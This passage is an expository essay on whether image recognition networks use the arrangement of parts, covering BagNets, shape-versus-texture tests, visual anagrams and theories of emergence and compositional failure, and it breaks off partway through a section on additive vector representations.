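"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words but describe different events. In English, word order determines who bites whom, so a rule that combined word meanings without regard to order would give both sentences the same meaning. Programs that sort documents by topic have often used such a rule, counting how many times each word occurs and ignoring the order. This representation, called a bag of words, works well enough for sorting because an article full of words like "inflation" and "mortgage" is probably about economics, whatever order the words are in.

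The spatial arrangement of parts in an image is the counterpart of word order in a sentence, and recognition networks can take it into account. Convolutional filters have a separate weight for each position, and vision transformers have position codes. But training may not teach a network to use either much. In ordinary photographs, fur, a wet nose and a floppy ear nearly always belong to a dog and appear in the usual places. Pairs of photographs that differ only in arrangement, as the two sentences about biting do, are extremely rare.

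### Adding up evidence from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network could recognise images without using the arrangement of distant parts. They replaced many of the 3 by 3 filters in the convolutional network ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, which cover only a single position, so no feature could depend on more than a small square of the image. They called these networks BagNets and trained versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

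A BagNet first turns each square patch into a list of 2,048 features. From these it computes a weighted sum for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which measures the evidence that the patch provides for that class. It then averages the evidence over all the patches and applies softmax to the averages. If e_c(p) is the evidence for class c in patch p, and there are n patches, the raw score for the class is

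z_c = (1/n) Σₚ e_c(p).

Because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, moving the patches around leaves every score unchanged, which makes a BagNet a pure case of the graded sum.

Brendel and Bethge point out that such a network would find more evidence for "bicycle" in five unconnected wheels than in a bicycle. As a made-up example, suppose a wheel provides 4 units of evidence, a frame 3, a saddle 2 and an empty patch 0, and the network averages the evidence over ten patches. The bicycle, with its two wheels, frame and saddle, scores 13/10 = 1.3, while the five wheels score 20/10 = 2.

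BagNets ignore how the parts of an object are arranged, but they do well on ordinary photographs, which rarely show the parts without the whole object. The correct class was among the top five answers for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures with patches 17 pixels wide, and for 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide. The first figure is about the same as for AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) use a stricter measure and report that the correct class came first for 41.4% of pictures with 9-pixel patches, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 61.3% with 33-pixel patches. A 9-pixel patch covers less than 0.2% of a picture 224 pixels wide, and even a 33-pixel patch covers only about 2%.

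Because the network scores each patch separately, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches provided the most evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up to the camera. The network recognized book jackets by the text on the cover, so it misclassified T-shirts with writing on them as book jackets.

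BagNets satisfy the principle of compositionality because the contents of an image's patches determine the score of the whole image. They resemble a language in which reordering the words of a sentence never changes its meaning. Arrangement still matters within a patch, where the filters can distinguish an eye from the same edges rearranged.

### What BagNets implied about ordinary networks

If a recogniser can do this well on ImageNet without using arrangement, training on ImageNet may not teach an ordinary network to use arrangement either. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of this in the standard networks of the time and found that the class scores of VGG-16, a convolutional network, correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. The two networks could have reached similar scores in different ways, so the researchers also tested how VGG-16 responded to scrambled pictures.

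A texture-synthesis program scrambled the pictures by moving their local features around while keeping the statistics of those features nearly the same. A scrambled dog has patches of fur and bits of eye all over the picture. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the program preserves the kind of features that such networks compute, which may not be the ones people use. The result does not extend to ResNets and DenseNets (another family of convolutional networks), because the program fails to produce good textures from their features.

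Another experiment tested whether evidence from different places simply adds up. If ℓ is the raw score for a class, a BagNet obeys

ℓ(full image) − ℓ(all regions masked) = Σᵢ [ℓ(full image) − ℓ(region i masked)],

provided the masked regions are further apart than the width of a patch. Brendel and Bethge masked a quarter of each image in separate squares, first one at a time and then all at once, and measured how closely the two sides agreed. In VGG-16 they found little interaction between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

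BagNets both add up evidence and ignore arrangement, but these are different properties. A network that only added up evidence could still take account of position by giving an eye more weight near the top of the picture than near the bottom. A network could also let the evidence for a wheel and a saddle interact, so that it detects when both are present, without registering where either is. The interactions in deeper networks therefore do not show that those networks used arrangement. The experiments are good evidence that VGG-16 worked much like a bag of features, and weaker evidence that ResNet and DenseNet did.

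### Animals put together the wrong way

Texture synthesis destroys nearly everything about an object's shape, but psychologists have made gentler changes using silhouettes. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues rearranged the parts of silhouettes that a network had classified correctly. This preserved many of the local edges but disrupted the overall shape. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the network gave the same labels as before. When they instead altered the fine detail of the outline and kept the overall shape, people had no trouble identifying the objects, but the network failed.

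In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) followed this up with silhouettes of animals. They cut each one in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right, and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's front legs were under its rump. People performed worse on these "Frankenstein" silhouettes than on intact ones, but convolutional networks did not. According to Gadget's *Even smartest AI can't match human eye*, changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to the arrangement.

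Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a nearly symmetric animal changes very little, and that plain black shapes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Poor performance on the intact silhouettes could also conceal an effect, because a network that often fails on the whole animal has less accuracy to lose. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier finding that networks classified silhouettes with about 40% accuracy. The 2018 experiment avoids this problem because it used only silhouettes the network had classified correctly.

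These results don't necessarily mean that the networks made a mistake, because a bear with its lower half reversed is still more like a bear than like any other animal on the list. Similarly, a reader can work out what "barked dog the" was probably meant to say. People's difficulty shows that they rely on arrangement. The networks had no such difficulty, so they can identify these pictures without it, but they might still be able to use it if the answer depended on it.

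People can be sensitive to the arrangement of parts even if one stage of their visual system is not. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner found that brain regions that respond selectively to categories of object do not distinguish natural pictures from scrambled versions with the same features. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive. Yet people easily see the difference, so their judgement must use other information. A network's internal vector could likewise lack information about arrangement that earlier layers contained.

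### Outlines without details, and details without outlines

In a much larger comparison, which news outlets reported in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, without a recognisable contour. A third kind were filled with many small objects placed side by side, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

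cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* and Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) report that none of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Neither report gives the size of the gap. Networks trained on images together with text came much closer to human accuracy overall, but according to cash.ch, they lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

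In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still recognize them by their contours. Most of the networks failed, labeling cats and butterflies as classes such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". A BagNet would make the same mistake, because nearly every patch inside the outline contains only crosses, and the patches along the edge are too few to outweigh the rest.

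Fragmented drawings pose a related problem. A short piece of line gives almost no information about the object, so a viewer can recognize a banana or a shovel only from the way the pieces line up. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, showed such drawings from 12 categories to 50 people and 1,038 networks. Most of the networks failed badly when the contours were fragmented.

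Silhouettes, crosses and broken lines look very different from the usual training photographs. As with black masks, a network may fail because the pictures are unfamiliar rather than because it cannot use the arrangement of parts. "Chain mail" is also a reasonable answer for a cat-shaped area of small crosses. The outline and the filling of such a picture support different answers, so the network's choice shows which has more influence, but not how well it can recognise either.

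Researchers have often measured the choice between shape and texture with pictures that combine, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answer "cat", while ResNet-50 usually classifies the pictures by texture. Doshi and colleagues criticise the resulting measure, shape bias, because it rises when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. They found that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised the measured bias substantially.

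Separate scores for shape and texture avoid this problem. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), people asked to name the shape were right in 87% of trials, and people asked to name the texture were right in 56%. Five leading networks classified the same kind of picture by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. The networks had to give one answer without being told which feature to name, which lowers both figures, but even their sum, 62%, is below people's score on shape alone.

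### The same patches, two different animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test much closer to comparing "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged one way to show, for example, a wolf and another way to show an elephant. Neither picture is a damaged version of the other. A recogniser that gets both right must use something other than the list of patches.

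They made the pairs, called visual anagrams, with an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually removes it, guided by a written description. At each step, the generator predicts how to make the picture look more like a wolf. It also shuffles the patches, predicts how to make the shuffled picture look more like an elephant, and puts the patches of that prediction back in the original order. It then applies both predictions together, so the patches come to form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The final set contains 72 pairs covering nine animals, all in the style of black paint on a grey background.

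The configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly, choosing from the nine animals each time. Guessing at random for each picture separately would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A recogniser that ignored arrangement would score zero, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same answer and get at least one wrong. It could still name half of the individual pictures correctly, which is why the test counts pairs.

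The researchers tested 86 trained networks. The scores they report for individual networks cover almost the whole range between guessing and human performance.

| Network | Design and training | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Convolutional, local features only | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Convolutional, local features only | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Convolutional, local features only | 5.5% |
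| ResNet50 | Convolutional, trained on labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, trained on images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, trained on images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, trained on images with text | 77.8% |

The best networks scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and then chose one of nine icons. With only 72 pairs, a score in the middle of the range has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The gap between DINOv2 and the image-text models is therefore less certain than the gap between these three models and the networks trained on labels.

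Moving the patches changes which edges meet along the seams, so a network might recognise a wolf from a few distinctive junctions. The BagNets' low scores rule out this shortcut. Their small windows also fall across the seams, so they can respond to these junctions, but doing so helped them very little.

Training mattered more than design. The labelled ViT-B/16 and SigLIP's ViT-B/16 are the same type of vision transformer and have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but SigLIP recognised both animals in more than three times as many pairs. Position codes and attention thus let a network use arrangement, but a transformer can reach good accuracy on ordinary photographs while using it much less.

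Which part of the training made the difference is less clear. Networks that learn from captions or unlabelled images are usually trained on far more pictures, including more paintings and drawings, than those that learn from ImageNet's labels. The anagrams look like paintings, so an unfamiliar style may explain some of the low scores. SigLIP also had the advantage of choosing directly among the nine animals' names, whereas most of the other networks answered through ImageNet's classes, with each animal given the score of its highest-scoring class. That advantage can't explain why DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP did well, since they answered through ImageNet's classes.

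Three methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the anagram score. One trains networks on pictures repainted in other styles, another trains them to withstand image changes designed to mislead them, and the third turns off all but the most active features in each layer. Across all 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score better predicted how much a network relied on the object rather than its background, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

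### Where arrangement enters the computation

To find out how DINOv2 uses arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted its attention in one layer at a time. DINOv2 divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and represents each patch as a vector. When each vector could draw only on those of patches within one or two steps, the anagram score collapsed, most of all when the restriction was in the middle layers. When each vector could draw only on those of more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The labelled ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Its score started lower and so could not fall as far, but its internal vector also changed less than DINOv2's.

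The researchers also compared the networks' internal vectors, which don't depend on how a network chooses its answer. They measured how similar the vectors were for pictures of different animals made from the same patches, and for pictures of the same animal made from different patches. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, the pictures with the same patches were more alike. By the final layers, two wolves made from different patches were more alike than a wolf and an elephant made from the same ones, and sharing patches no longer made any difference. In ResNet50, pictures with the same patches remained more alike through the last layer. This supports the view that ResNet50's low score reflects how it represents the pictures, although an unfamiliar painting style could also affect its internal vectors.

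Kato, He and colleagues found that image-text models lost their advantage when shape was all they had. The anagram results seem to conflict with this, perhaps because the tests require different abilities. Each anagram patch is 64 pixels wide and contains painted detail, perhaps something that could be an ear or part of a trunk, and the network has to put these pieces together. A silhouette has no such detail. A network might use arrangement well when the parts are informative and still recognise little from an outline.

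Visual anagrams also differ from "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" because rearranging the parts can change what each part depicts. "Dog" means the same in both sentences, but a painted patch may look like part of a wolf's ear in one picture and a fold of an elephant's skin in the other. The pairs are closer to "listen" and "silent", which share letters rather than meaningful words. Doshi and colleagues say that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and does not directly probe how meaningful parts combine. A closer match for the two sentences would be one picture of a dog biting a man and another of the man biting the dog. The recogniser would have to identify the same dog and man in both, and also register which is biting. A network that succeeds with anagrams may still fail at this, and CLIP often fails to distinguish a caption from a reordering of its words.

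## Compositional failure and emergence

In a visual anagram, 16 painted patches can show a wolf even though most of them look like nothing in particular on their own. The picture's content may therefore seem to come from the whole rather than from its parts. The computer scientist Jules Hedges defends a general version of this idea in a blog post about compositionality. According to a passage quoted in *Compositional components, emergent protocols*, Hedges holds that "the opposite of compositionality is emergent effects", meaning effects that make a system more than the sum of its parts.

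Hedges calls a system compositional when people can build it from smaller systems and reason about it piece by piece in the same way. A programmer works out what each function does, then what a module made of those functions does, and finally what the whole program does. If joining two modules produces behaviour that neither module has, this method fails, because someone who understands both modules still does not understand the combination. A technique for solving a problem may then be useless for a problem ten times as large. Hedges thinks science faces the same obstacle, since it explains things by dividing them into smaller components. Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018) gives biology and game theory as Hedges's examples of emergent systems.

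The argument seems to apply to image recognition networks too. Suppose a network detects a face only when two eyes and a mouth are visible together. A researcher who recorded its response to each patch separately would find no face detection and would have no reason to predict one.

Hedges is right that nobody can predict a whole from its parts alone. But under the principle of compositionality, the whole also depends on how the parts are combined, and a rule for combining them can introduce something new.

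### Wholes with properties that their parts lack

Pelletier points out in *Holism and Compositionality* that people use "compositionality" for two ideas. One is that a whole contains only material from its parts, like a tower of building blocks. The other is the linguists' principle that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A function can return something that was in none of its inputs, so a whole that is more than the sum of its parts refutes the building-block idea but not the linguists' principle.

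One of Pelletier's examples is a drawing of four heavy black corners in which people see a square. None of the corners is a square, but a square appears whenever the corners are in the right places. Similarly, neither hydrogen nor oxygen is water, but chemists can explain water by how the two combine.

Call a property P of a whole x emergent if none of its parts x₁, …, xₙ has it alone:

P(x) is true, but P(x₁), …, P(xₙ) are all false.

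This definition is easy to meet. For example, a bag of apples can weigh a kilogram although no single apple in it does. One could reserve "emergent" for properties that the parts and their arrangement do not determine, but then emergence would conflict with composition by definition, and the square and the water would no longer count as emergent.

Recognisers often show emergence in this sense. Whenever a minimal sufficient explanation contains several patches, those patches together keep the score close to the full image's, but no single patch does.

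### The substitution test

Compositional failure means that the verdicts on the parts, together with their arrangement, do not fix the verdict on the whole. To show this, one needs two wholes with the same arrangement. Each part of one must have the same verdict as the corresponding part of the other, but the verdicts on the wholes must differ. If v is the verdict and F puts the parts in their places, then

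v(aᵢ) = v(bᵢ) for every i, but v(F(a₁, …, aₙ)) ≠ v(F(b₁, …, bₙ)).

No rule could compute the verdict on the whole from the verdicts on these parts, because it would have to return two different results for the same input.

In the substitution test, the experimenter looks for such cases by changing one part of a picture at a time. The experimenter shows the recogniser a patch alone, finds another patch that gets the same label, replaces the original with it, and checks whether the label for the whole picture changes.

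Swapping one patch at a time is enough to find a compositional failure. If a network labels two images differently but gives their corresponding patches the same labels, then turning the first image into the second patch by patch must change the label of the whole image at some step, even though the old and new patches at that step have the same label. One such change proves compositional failure, provided the swap did nothing else, such as leaving a visible seam. Many swaps without such a change do not prove that the network is compositional, because the next swap might reveal a failure.

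In semantics, the result of the test depends on what counts as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the logician Rudolf Carnap. "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero" are both true. Adding "necessarily" to the front makes the first false, since Caesar might have lost, but leaves the second true. So if a sentence's meaning were just its truth value, composition would fail here. Carnap used a richer kind of meaning, the intension, which gives the sentence's truth value in every possible situation. The two sentences have different intensions, so swapping them no longer counts as replacing a part with one that has the same meaning.

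An experimenter can make a recogniser's output more detailed in the same way, by recording scores as well as labels. Suppose a recogniser labels two patches "wheel", one with a score of 0.9 and the other with a score of 0.4. If replacing one with the other makes the whole picture lose the label "car", composition has failed for labels, but the swap doesn't show that it has failed for scores, because the two patches had different scores.

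More detailed outputs also make the test stricter, because any change in the score of the whole counts, even if the label stays the same. A recogniser can therefore pass the test for labels and fail it for scores, or the reverse, so a claim that composition has failed needs to specify the level of detail at which it was tested.

### Four toy cases

Emergence and compositional failure can occur separately or together. A recogniser might give a label to each of two neighbouring patches and another label to the pair.

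| What occurs | Labels of the two patches | Label of the pair | Label after replacing a patch with another that has the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | "car", "car" | "car" | Always "car" |
| Emergence only | "dots", "curve" | "face" | Always "face" |
| Failure only | "car", "wheel" | "car" | "wheel" for some replacements |
| Both | "nothing", "nothing" | "face" | "nothing" for some replacements |

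When only emergence occurs, neither patch on its own has anything to do with faces, but any patch of dots next to any curve gives the label "face". A researcher who learned this rule from a few pictures could apply it to all the others. When only failure occurs, the pair always has the same label as one of its patches, so nothing emerges. But two patches labelled "wheel" can affect the pair's label differently, so "wheel" must leave out something that affects the result, perhaps the size of the wheel.

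The last case helps explain why people treat emergence and failure as the same thing. "Nothing" is a catch-all label that covers both patches of sky and patches that could form a face. Suppose an experimenter finds each patch's label by covering its neighbour with a grey square, and the recogniser also labels the square "nothing". The recogniser labels a patch beside the square "nothing". Replacing the square with the other patch changes the pair's label to "face", even though the square and that patch have the same label, so composition has failed.

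If a recogniser gives all uninformative parts the same label, compositionality fails whenever a new label emerges from those parts. It fails in the earlier graded sum, where patches that were each labelled "not car" together gave "car", although that failure disappears if the recogniser outputs raw scores instead of labels. Hedges's claim is plausible for coarse labels, but not for outputs detailed enough to distinguish dots from sky.

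Recognition can fail suddenly under occlusion in any of the four cases. With emergence alone, covering the curve removes the face. With both emergence and compositional failure, covering either patch removes it. With compositional failure alone, covering the "car" patch leaves the label "wheel". The label can also vanish at once when neither occurs. For example, a recogniser that always gives the pair the label of its left patch loses that label when the left patch is covered, although its rule is perfectly regular and nothing emerges.

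The substitution test requires replacing a part with something that gets the same verdict, and covering a wheel usually replaces it with something that gets a different one. Flipping half of an animal's silhouette isn't a substitution either, because it changes the arrangement. Comparing two masks comes closer. If a network gives a black square and a grey square the same label in isolation, but labels a photograph differently depending on which square covers part of it, composition has failed for labels.

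Occlusion experiments can establish emergence if the experimenter also shows the network each part by itself and confirms that none gets the label of the whole. A single case in which the network fails to recognize an object once a part is covered is not enough.

### Generative effects

In *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, Adam and Dahleh (2019) developed a mathematical theory of emergence to study contagion and cascading failures, in which trouble in one part of a system spreads to others. *On the Mathematical Structure of Cascade Effects and Emergent Phenomena* (2019) explains why the theory needs an observer. Connecting two systems just gives a connected system. Surprising effects appear only once someone decides which features to observe and which to leave hidden.

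*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) illustrates this with connections among three points. Suppose the points are an infected person, a vulnerable person and a third person. One local authority knows of contact between the infected person and the third person, and another knows of contact between the third person and the vulnerable one. Asked whether the infection can reach the vulnerable person, each authority answers no, and combining their answers still gives no. Pooling the contact records before answering reveals the route through the third person, so the answer becomes yes.

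Write A and B for the two sets of contacts, A ∨ B for the system that results from joining them, and Φ for the observation, here a yes-or-no answer. The same symbol ∨ joins observations. For yes-or-no answers it means "or", and "yes" ranks above "no". Adding contacts can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, so the observation of the joined system ranks at least as high as the observation of either part:

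Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B).

Fong and Spivak say that the observation has a generative effect when its result for the join is greater than the join of its results for the separate parts.

In a picture, A and B can be two sets of visible patches, and A ∨ B is then both sets shown together. Φ is "yes" when the recogniser labels what it is shown "car". A generative effect occurs when the recogniser labels neither set alone "car" but gives that label to both together.

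Real recognisers don't always satisfy the theory's assumptions. One assumption is that showing more of a picture never loses the label, but ResNet50 stopped labelling a picture "ladybug" when Kelly and Chockler revealed more of its pixels. The verdict on the join is then less than the join of the verdicts, not greater. Adam and Dahleh also require a single simplest system behind every observation. For the label "car", this would be a sufficient set of patches that every other sufficient set contains, and a picture with two separate sufficient sets has none. Fong and Spivak's simpler definition does not need this condition, so it suits recognisers better.

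With yes-or-no observations, a generative effect always involves both emergence and compositional failure. Suppose A and B each give "no" but A ∨ B gives "yes", which is emergence. If we replace B with A, both parts still give "no", but the whole is now A ∨ A, which equals A and so gives "no". The observations of the parts therefore don't determine the observation of the whole, which is compositional failure.

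More detailed observations separate the two. Suppose a recogniser can report "dots", "curve", "dots and curve" or "face", with "face" ranked above the others. Joining the verdicts "dots" and "curve" gives only "dots and curve", but the recogniser reports "face" when the pictures themselves are joined. This is a generative effect, but if dots and a curve always give "face", a rule can predict it.

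Adam and Dahleh write that phenomena like contagion arise exactly because compositionality fails in various ways. This sounds like Hedges's claim, but they call a property compositional only if it survives the joining of systems or behaves very well under it. That is much more demanding than being computable by some rule.

They also stress that generative effects are not intrinsic to a system. An observer who sees everything about the parts finds none, and neither does one who sees nothing. They reconnect the parts to the whole by extracting extra information from each part about its hidden potential to produce new effects. Fong and Spivak likewise conclude that only a more detailed observation that includes the third point can solve the problem in the contagion example.

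### Why the combining rule has to be simple

A sceptic may object that if more detailed verdicts can remove some compositional failures, detailed enough verdicts can remove them all. If each patch's verdict is its exact pixels, no two different patches share a verdict, so no swap can reveal a failure, just as in a language without synonyms. Internal vectors have nearly the same problem, because two different patches almost never produce exactly the same numbers.

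Pelletier describes similar tricks in semantics, such as making each word part of its own meaning or assuming two grammatical structures where there seemed to be one. Pelletier thinks a new grammatical structure needs independent evidence. If the only reason to add it is to save compositionality, the principle has become a methodological preference rather than a discovery about language.

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by requiring the combining function to be simple. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

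They illustrate the difference with a lookup table that lists a separate meaning for every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences of M words, the table needs Vᴹ entries. If each word instead contributes its own piece of the meaning and a rule puts the pieces next to each other, V entries are enough. For pictures made of four patches, each of one of 100 types, the table would need 100 million entries and the rule only 100. Both the table and the rule are functions from parts to wholes, but someone who knew the rule could apply it to combinations that nobody had listed.

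Elmoznino and colleagues turn this into a score for a collection of internal vectors Z. They imagine the shortest program that reproduces the vectors by first describing each one in a code of reusable symbols, W, and then translating the descriptions back into vectors. The score is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W).

The numerator is the length of the whole program, which includes the descriptions, the translation rule and any corrections for the rule's errors. The denominator is the length of the rule and the corrections alone.

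Suppose the descriptions take 900 units, and the rule takes 100 and needs no corrections. The score is 1,000/100 = 10. If the rule were a lookup table of 8,100 units, the score would be 9,000/8,100, or about 1.1. If the short rule often went wrong and needed 800 units of corrections, the score would be 1,800/900 = 2. Exceptions lower the score whether they are in the rule or in the corrections. A network that responded identically to every picture would also score low, because there would be almost nothing to describe.

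Emergence does not necessarily lower the score, because the rule that dots next to a curve give "face" takes one line, however many pictures it covers. If each "wheel" patch had its own unpredictable effect, describing the recogniser would require a separate entry for each patch or a more detailed code for wheels.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested artificial representations in which the meaning of a word depended to varying degrees on its neighbours. Their compositionality score fell steadily as larger groups of words needed separate dictionary entries. By this measure, composition is a matter of degree, so a language with a few idioms can still be largely compositional.

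Requiring a simple rule answers much of the objection, but simplicity needs a standard of comparison. A network with millions of weights is a long rule, but far shorter than a list of every possible picture with its label. To show that the network is compositional, researchers would need a rule that predicts its outputs for whole pictures from its outputs for their parts, and that is much shorter than the network. For a BagNet, averaging the evidence from each patch is such a rule. For other recognisers, the length of the best rule is usually unknown. Kolmogorov complexity is also intractable to compute in general, and Elmoznino and colleagues could calculate their score exactly only for artificial representations whose rules they had written themselves.

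The same demand preserves what is right in Hedges's argument. Lambda the Ultimate mentions the spectral gap, a feature of a material's energy levels. The physicist David Pérez-García and his co-authors proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can determine from a description of the particles' interactions whether a material has one. The parts and their interactions may fix the answer, but knowing this does not help anyone work it out. Hedges is concerned with whether people can understand a system through its parts, which requires a rule they can find and use.

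In a later blog post that has not been peer reviewed, Elmoznino almost reverses Hedges's claim by defining compositionality as the emergence of new shared structure. The main example is a computer program in two halves, each of which calculates the length of a vector once. A separate function for this calculation is useful only in the whole program, which becomes shorter when the function is written once and called twice.

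On this definition, a program is compositional if its best library of reusable functions differs from the best libraries of its parts. In the terms of the substitution test, however, this is a compositional failure for libraries. Two halves with empty libraries may or may not share code, so their libraries do not determine the library of the whole, although the halves themselves do. Elmoznino and Hedges therefore use "compositional" for nearly opposite results, even though they could agree about what joining the halves produces.

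### Emergent features in language

If emergence ruled out composition, ordinary phrases such as "peeled apple" would not be compositional either. People think of a peeled apple as white, although they do not think of apples or peeled things as white. Psychologists call such features emergent because people ascribe them to the combined concept but to neither of its components. Living in a bowl, which is typical of the pet fish discussed earlier, is another emergent feature.

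Emergent features contradict the building-block view of concepts. Pelletier reports that conference participants called the typical pet fish compositional on the grounds that the typical pet and the typical fish already contained all the relevant material. The bowl a typical pet fish lives in is a counterexample, unless the concept of the typical pet or the typical fish already includes it.

Whether emergent features also contradict the functional view depends on what each concept contributes. If "apple" contributes knowledge of the fruit's inside as well as its outside, a general rule that peeling removes the outside can predict that a peeled apple is white. If "apple" contributes only the features that people list first, such as being round, red or green, the rule can't predict this, because it would give the same result for a fruit with those features but red flesh.

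The idea that pet fish live in bowls is harder to derive in this way. People get it from seeing or hearing about pet fish, so neither concept need contain it. Someone unfamiliar with the practice could understand "pet fish" without thinking of a bowl, so the bowl may belong to what people know about pet fish rather than to what the phrase means.

A recogniser has no such division between meaning and knowledge, because everything it has learned from its training pictures can affect the same score. Glass bowls in photographs of pet fish may raise the score for "pet fish" without a corresponding change in the scores for "pet" and "fish".

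### Abilities that appear suddenly during training

Machine learning researchers often use "emergence" differently, for an ability that a network lacks for much of its training and then acquires quickly. This sense concerns a surprising change over time, so a trained network can show emergence in the earlier sense even if all its abilities developed gradually.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how abilities appear suddenly in small image generators. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained a generator on four of the eight combinations and regularly asked it to draw the other four during training. The generator produced rough shapes and sizes by about the 4th pass through the data. Around the 20th pass, it began to use blue in combinations that differed from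 a training combination in only one feature. Small blue triangles differed from every training combination in at least two features, and the generator learned to draw them only around the 40th pass, when it improved suddenly.

The researchers trained separate classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of each generated picture. They defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to the requested features. If all three probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9, their average rises by 0.4, but the product rises by 0.6, from about 0.13 to 0.73. Most of the product's increase comes near the end. With ten features, the product would rise from about 0.001 to 0.35.

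Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of learning. Suppose each of n skills has a probability p of being learned at every step, independently of the others, and the network never forgets a skill. The probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

If a network has a probability p of 0.1 of learning a given skill at each step, the probability that it has the skill is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.96 after 30. If it learns ten such skills independently, the probability that it has all ten rises from about 0.01 to 0.65 between those steps. An ability that requires many skills can therefore appear rather abruptly even if the network learns each skill at a steady rate.

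On this account, the sudden ability is evidence of composition, because none of the skills is enough alone but together they determine the generator's success. If the account is correct, the result contradicts Hedges's claim. But the experiment supports the account less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers defined accuracy as the product of the three results, which guaranteed the multiplicative pattern. When they added the results instead, progress looked smooth. They consider the sum misleading because a blue triangle is not a success if the request was for a blue circle. Researchers could test the account independently by asking people whether each whole picture matched the request, then checking whether the three skills predicted their answers.

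The jump has another cause besides the product. The generator learned to change colour later than the other features, which held back the combination. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order of learning with photographs of faces, where they varied gender, smiling and hair colour, but one new combination developed earlier than its distance from the training data predicted. They present the role of multiplication in large networks as a hypothesis and caution that results from simple pictures may not carry over.

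The explanation also assumes that the generator has learned separate skills. In another experiment, the researchers paired the code for one feature only with pictures of small blue triangles during training. The generator then drew small triangles whenever it received that code, even when the rest of the request called for a circle. Further training on the missing combinations did not correct the error.

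## Familiar parts in new combinations

Okawa and colleagues trained their image generators on some combinations of shape, colour and size, then tested them on the rest. Researchers can test a recogniser in the same way, for example by training it on red cars, red cups and blue cups and then showing it a blue car. This is the most direct test of systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has only memorised its training combinations should fail, while one that represents colour and object separately could succeed.

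### One vector for each concept value

Suppose that a concept such as colour can take several values, such as red and blue. A recogniser's internal vectors have additive structure if each value has its own vector, and the vector for a picture is the sum of the vectors for its values:

z(c₁, …, cₘ) = u₁(c₁) + … + uₘ(cₘ),

where c₁ to cₘ are the picture's values for m concepts. The vector for a blue car is then u(blue) + u(car).

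Additive structure makes it possible to predict the vector for a blue car from three other pictures. Subtracting the red cup from the blue cup cancels the cup and leaves the change from red to blue. Adding that change to the red car gives

z(blue car) = z(red car) + z(blue cup) − z(red cup).

In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, let red be (3, 0), blue (−1, 2), car (1, 4) and cup (2, −1). Adding the vectors puts the red car at (4, 4), the red cup at (5, −1) and the blue cup at (1, 1). The formula gives (4 + 1 − 5, 4 + 1 + 1) = (0, 6) for the blue car, which is also the sum of blue and car.

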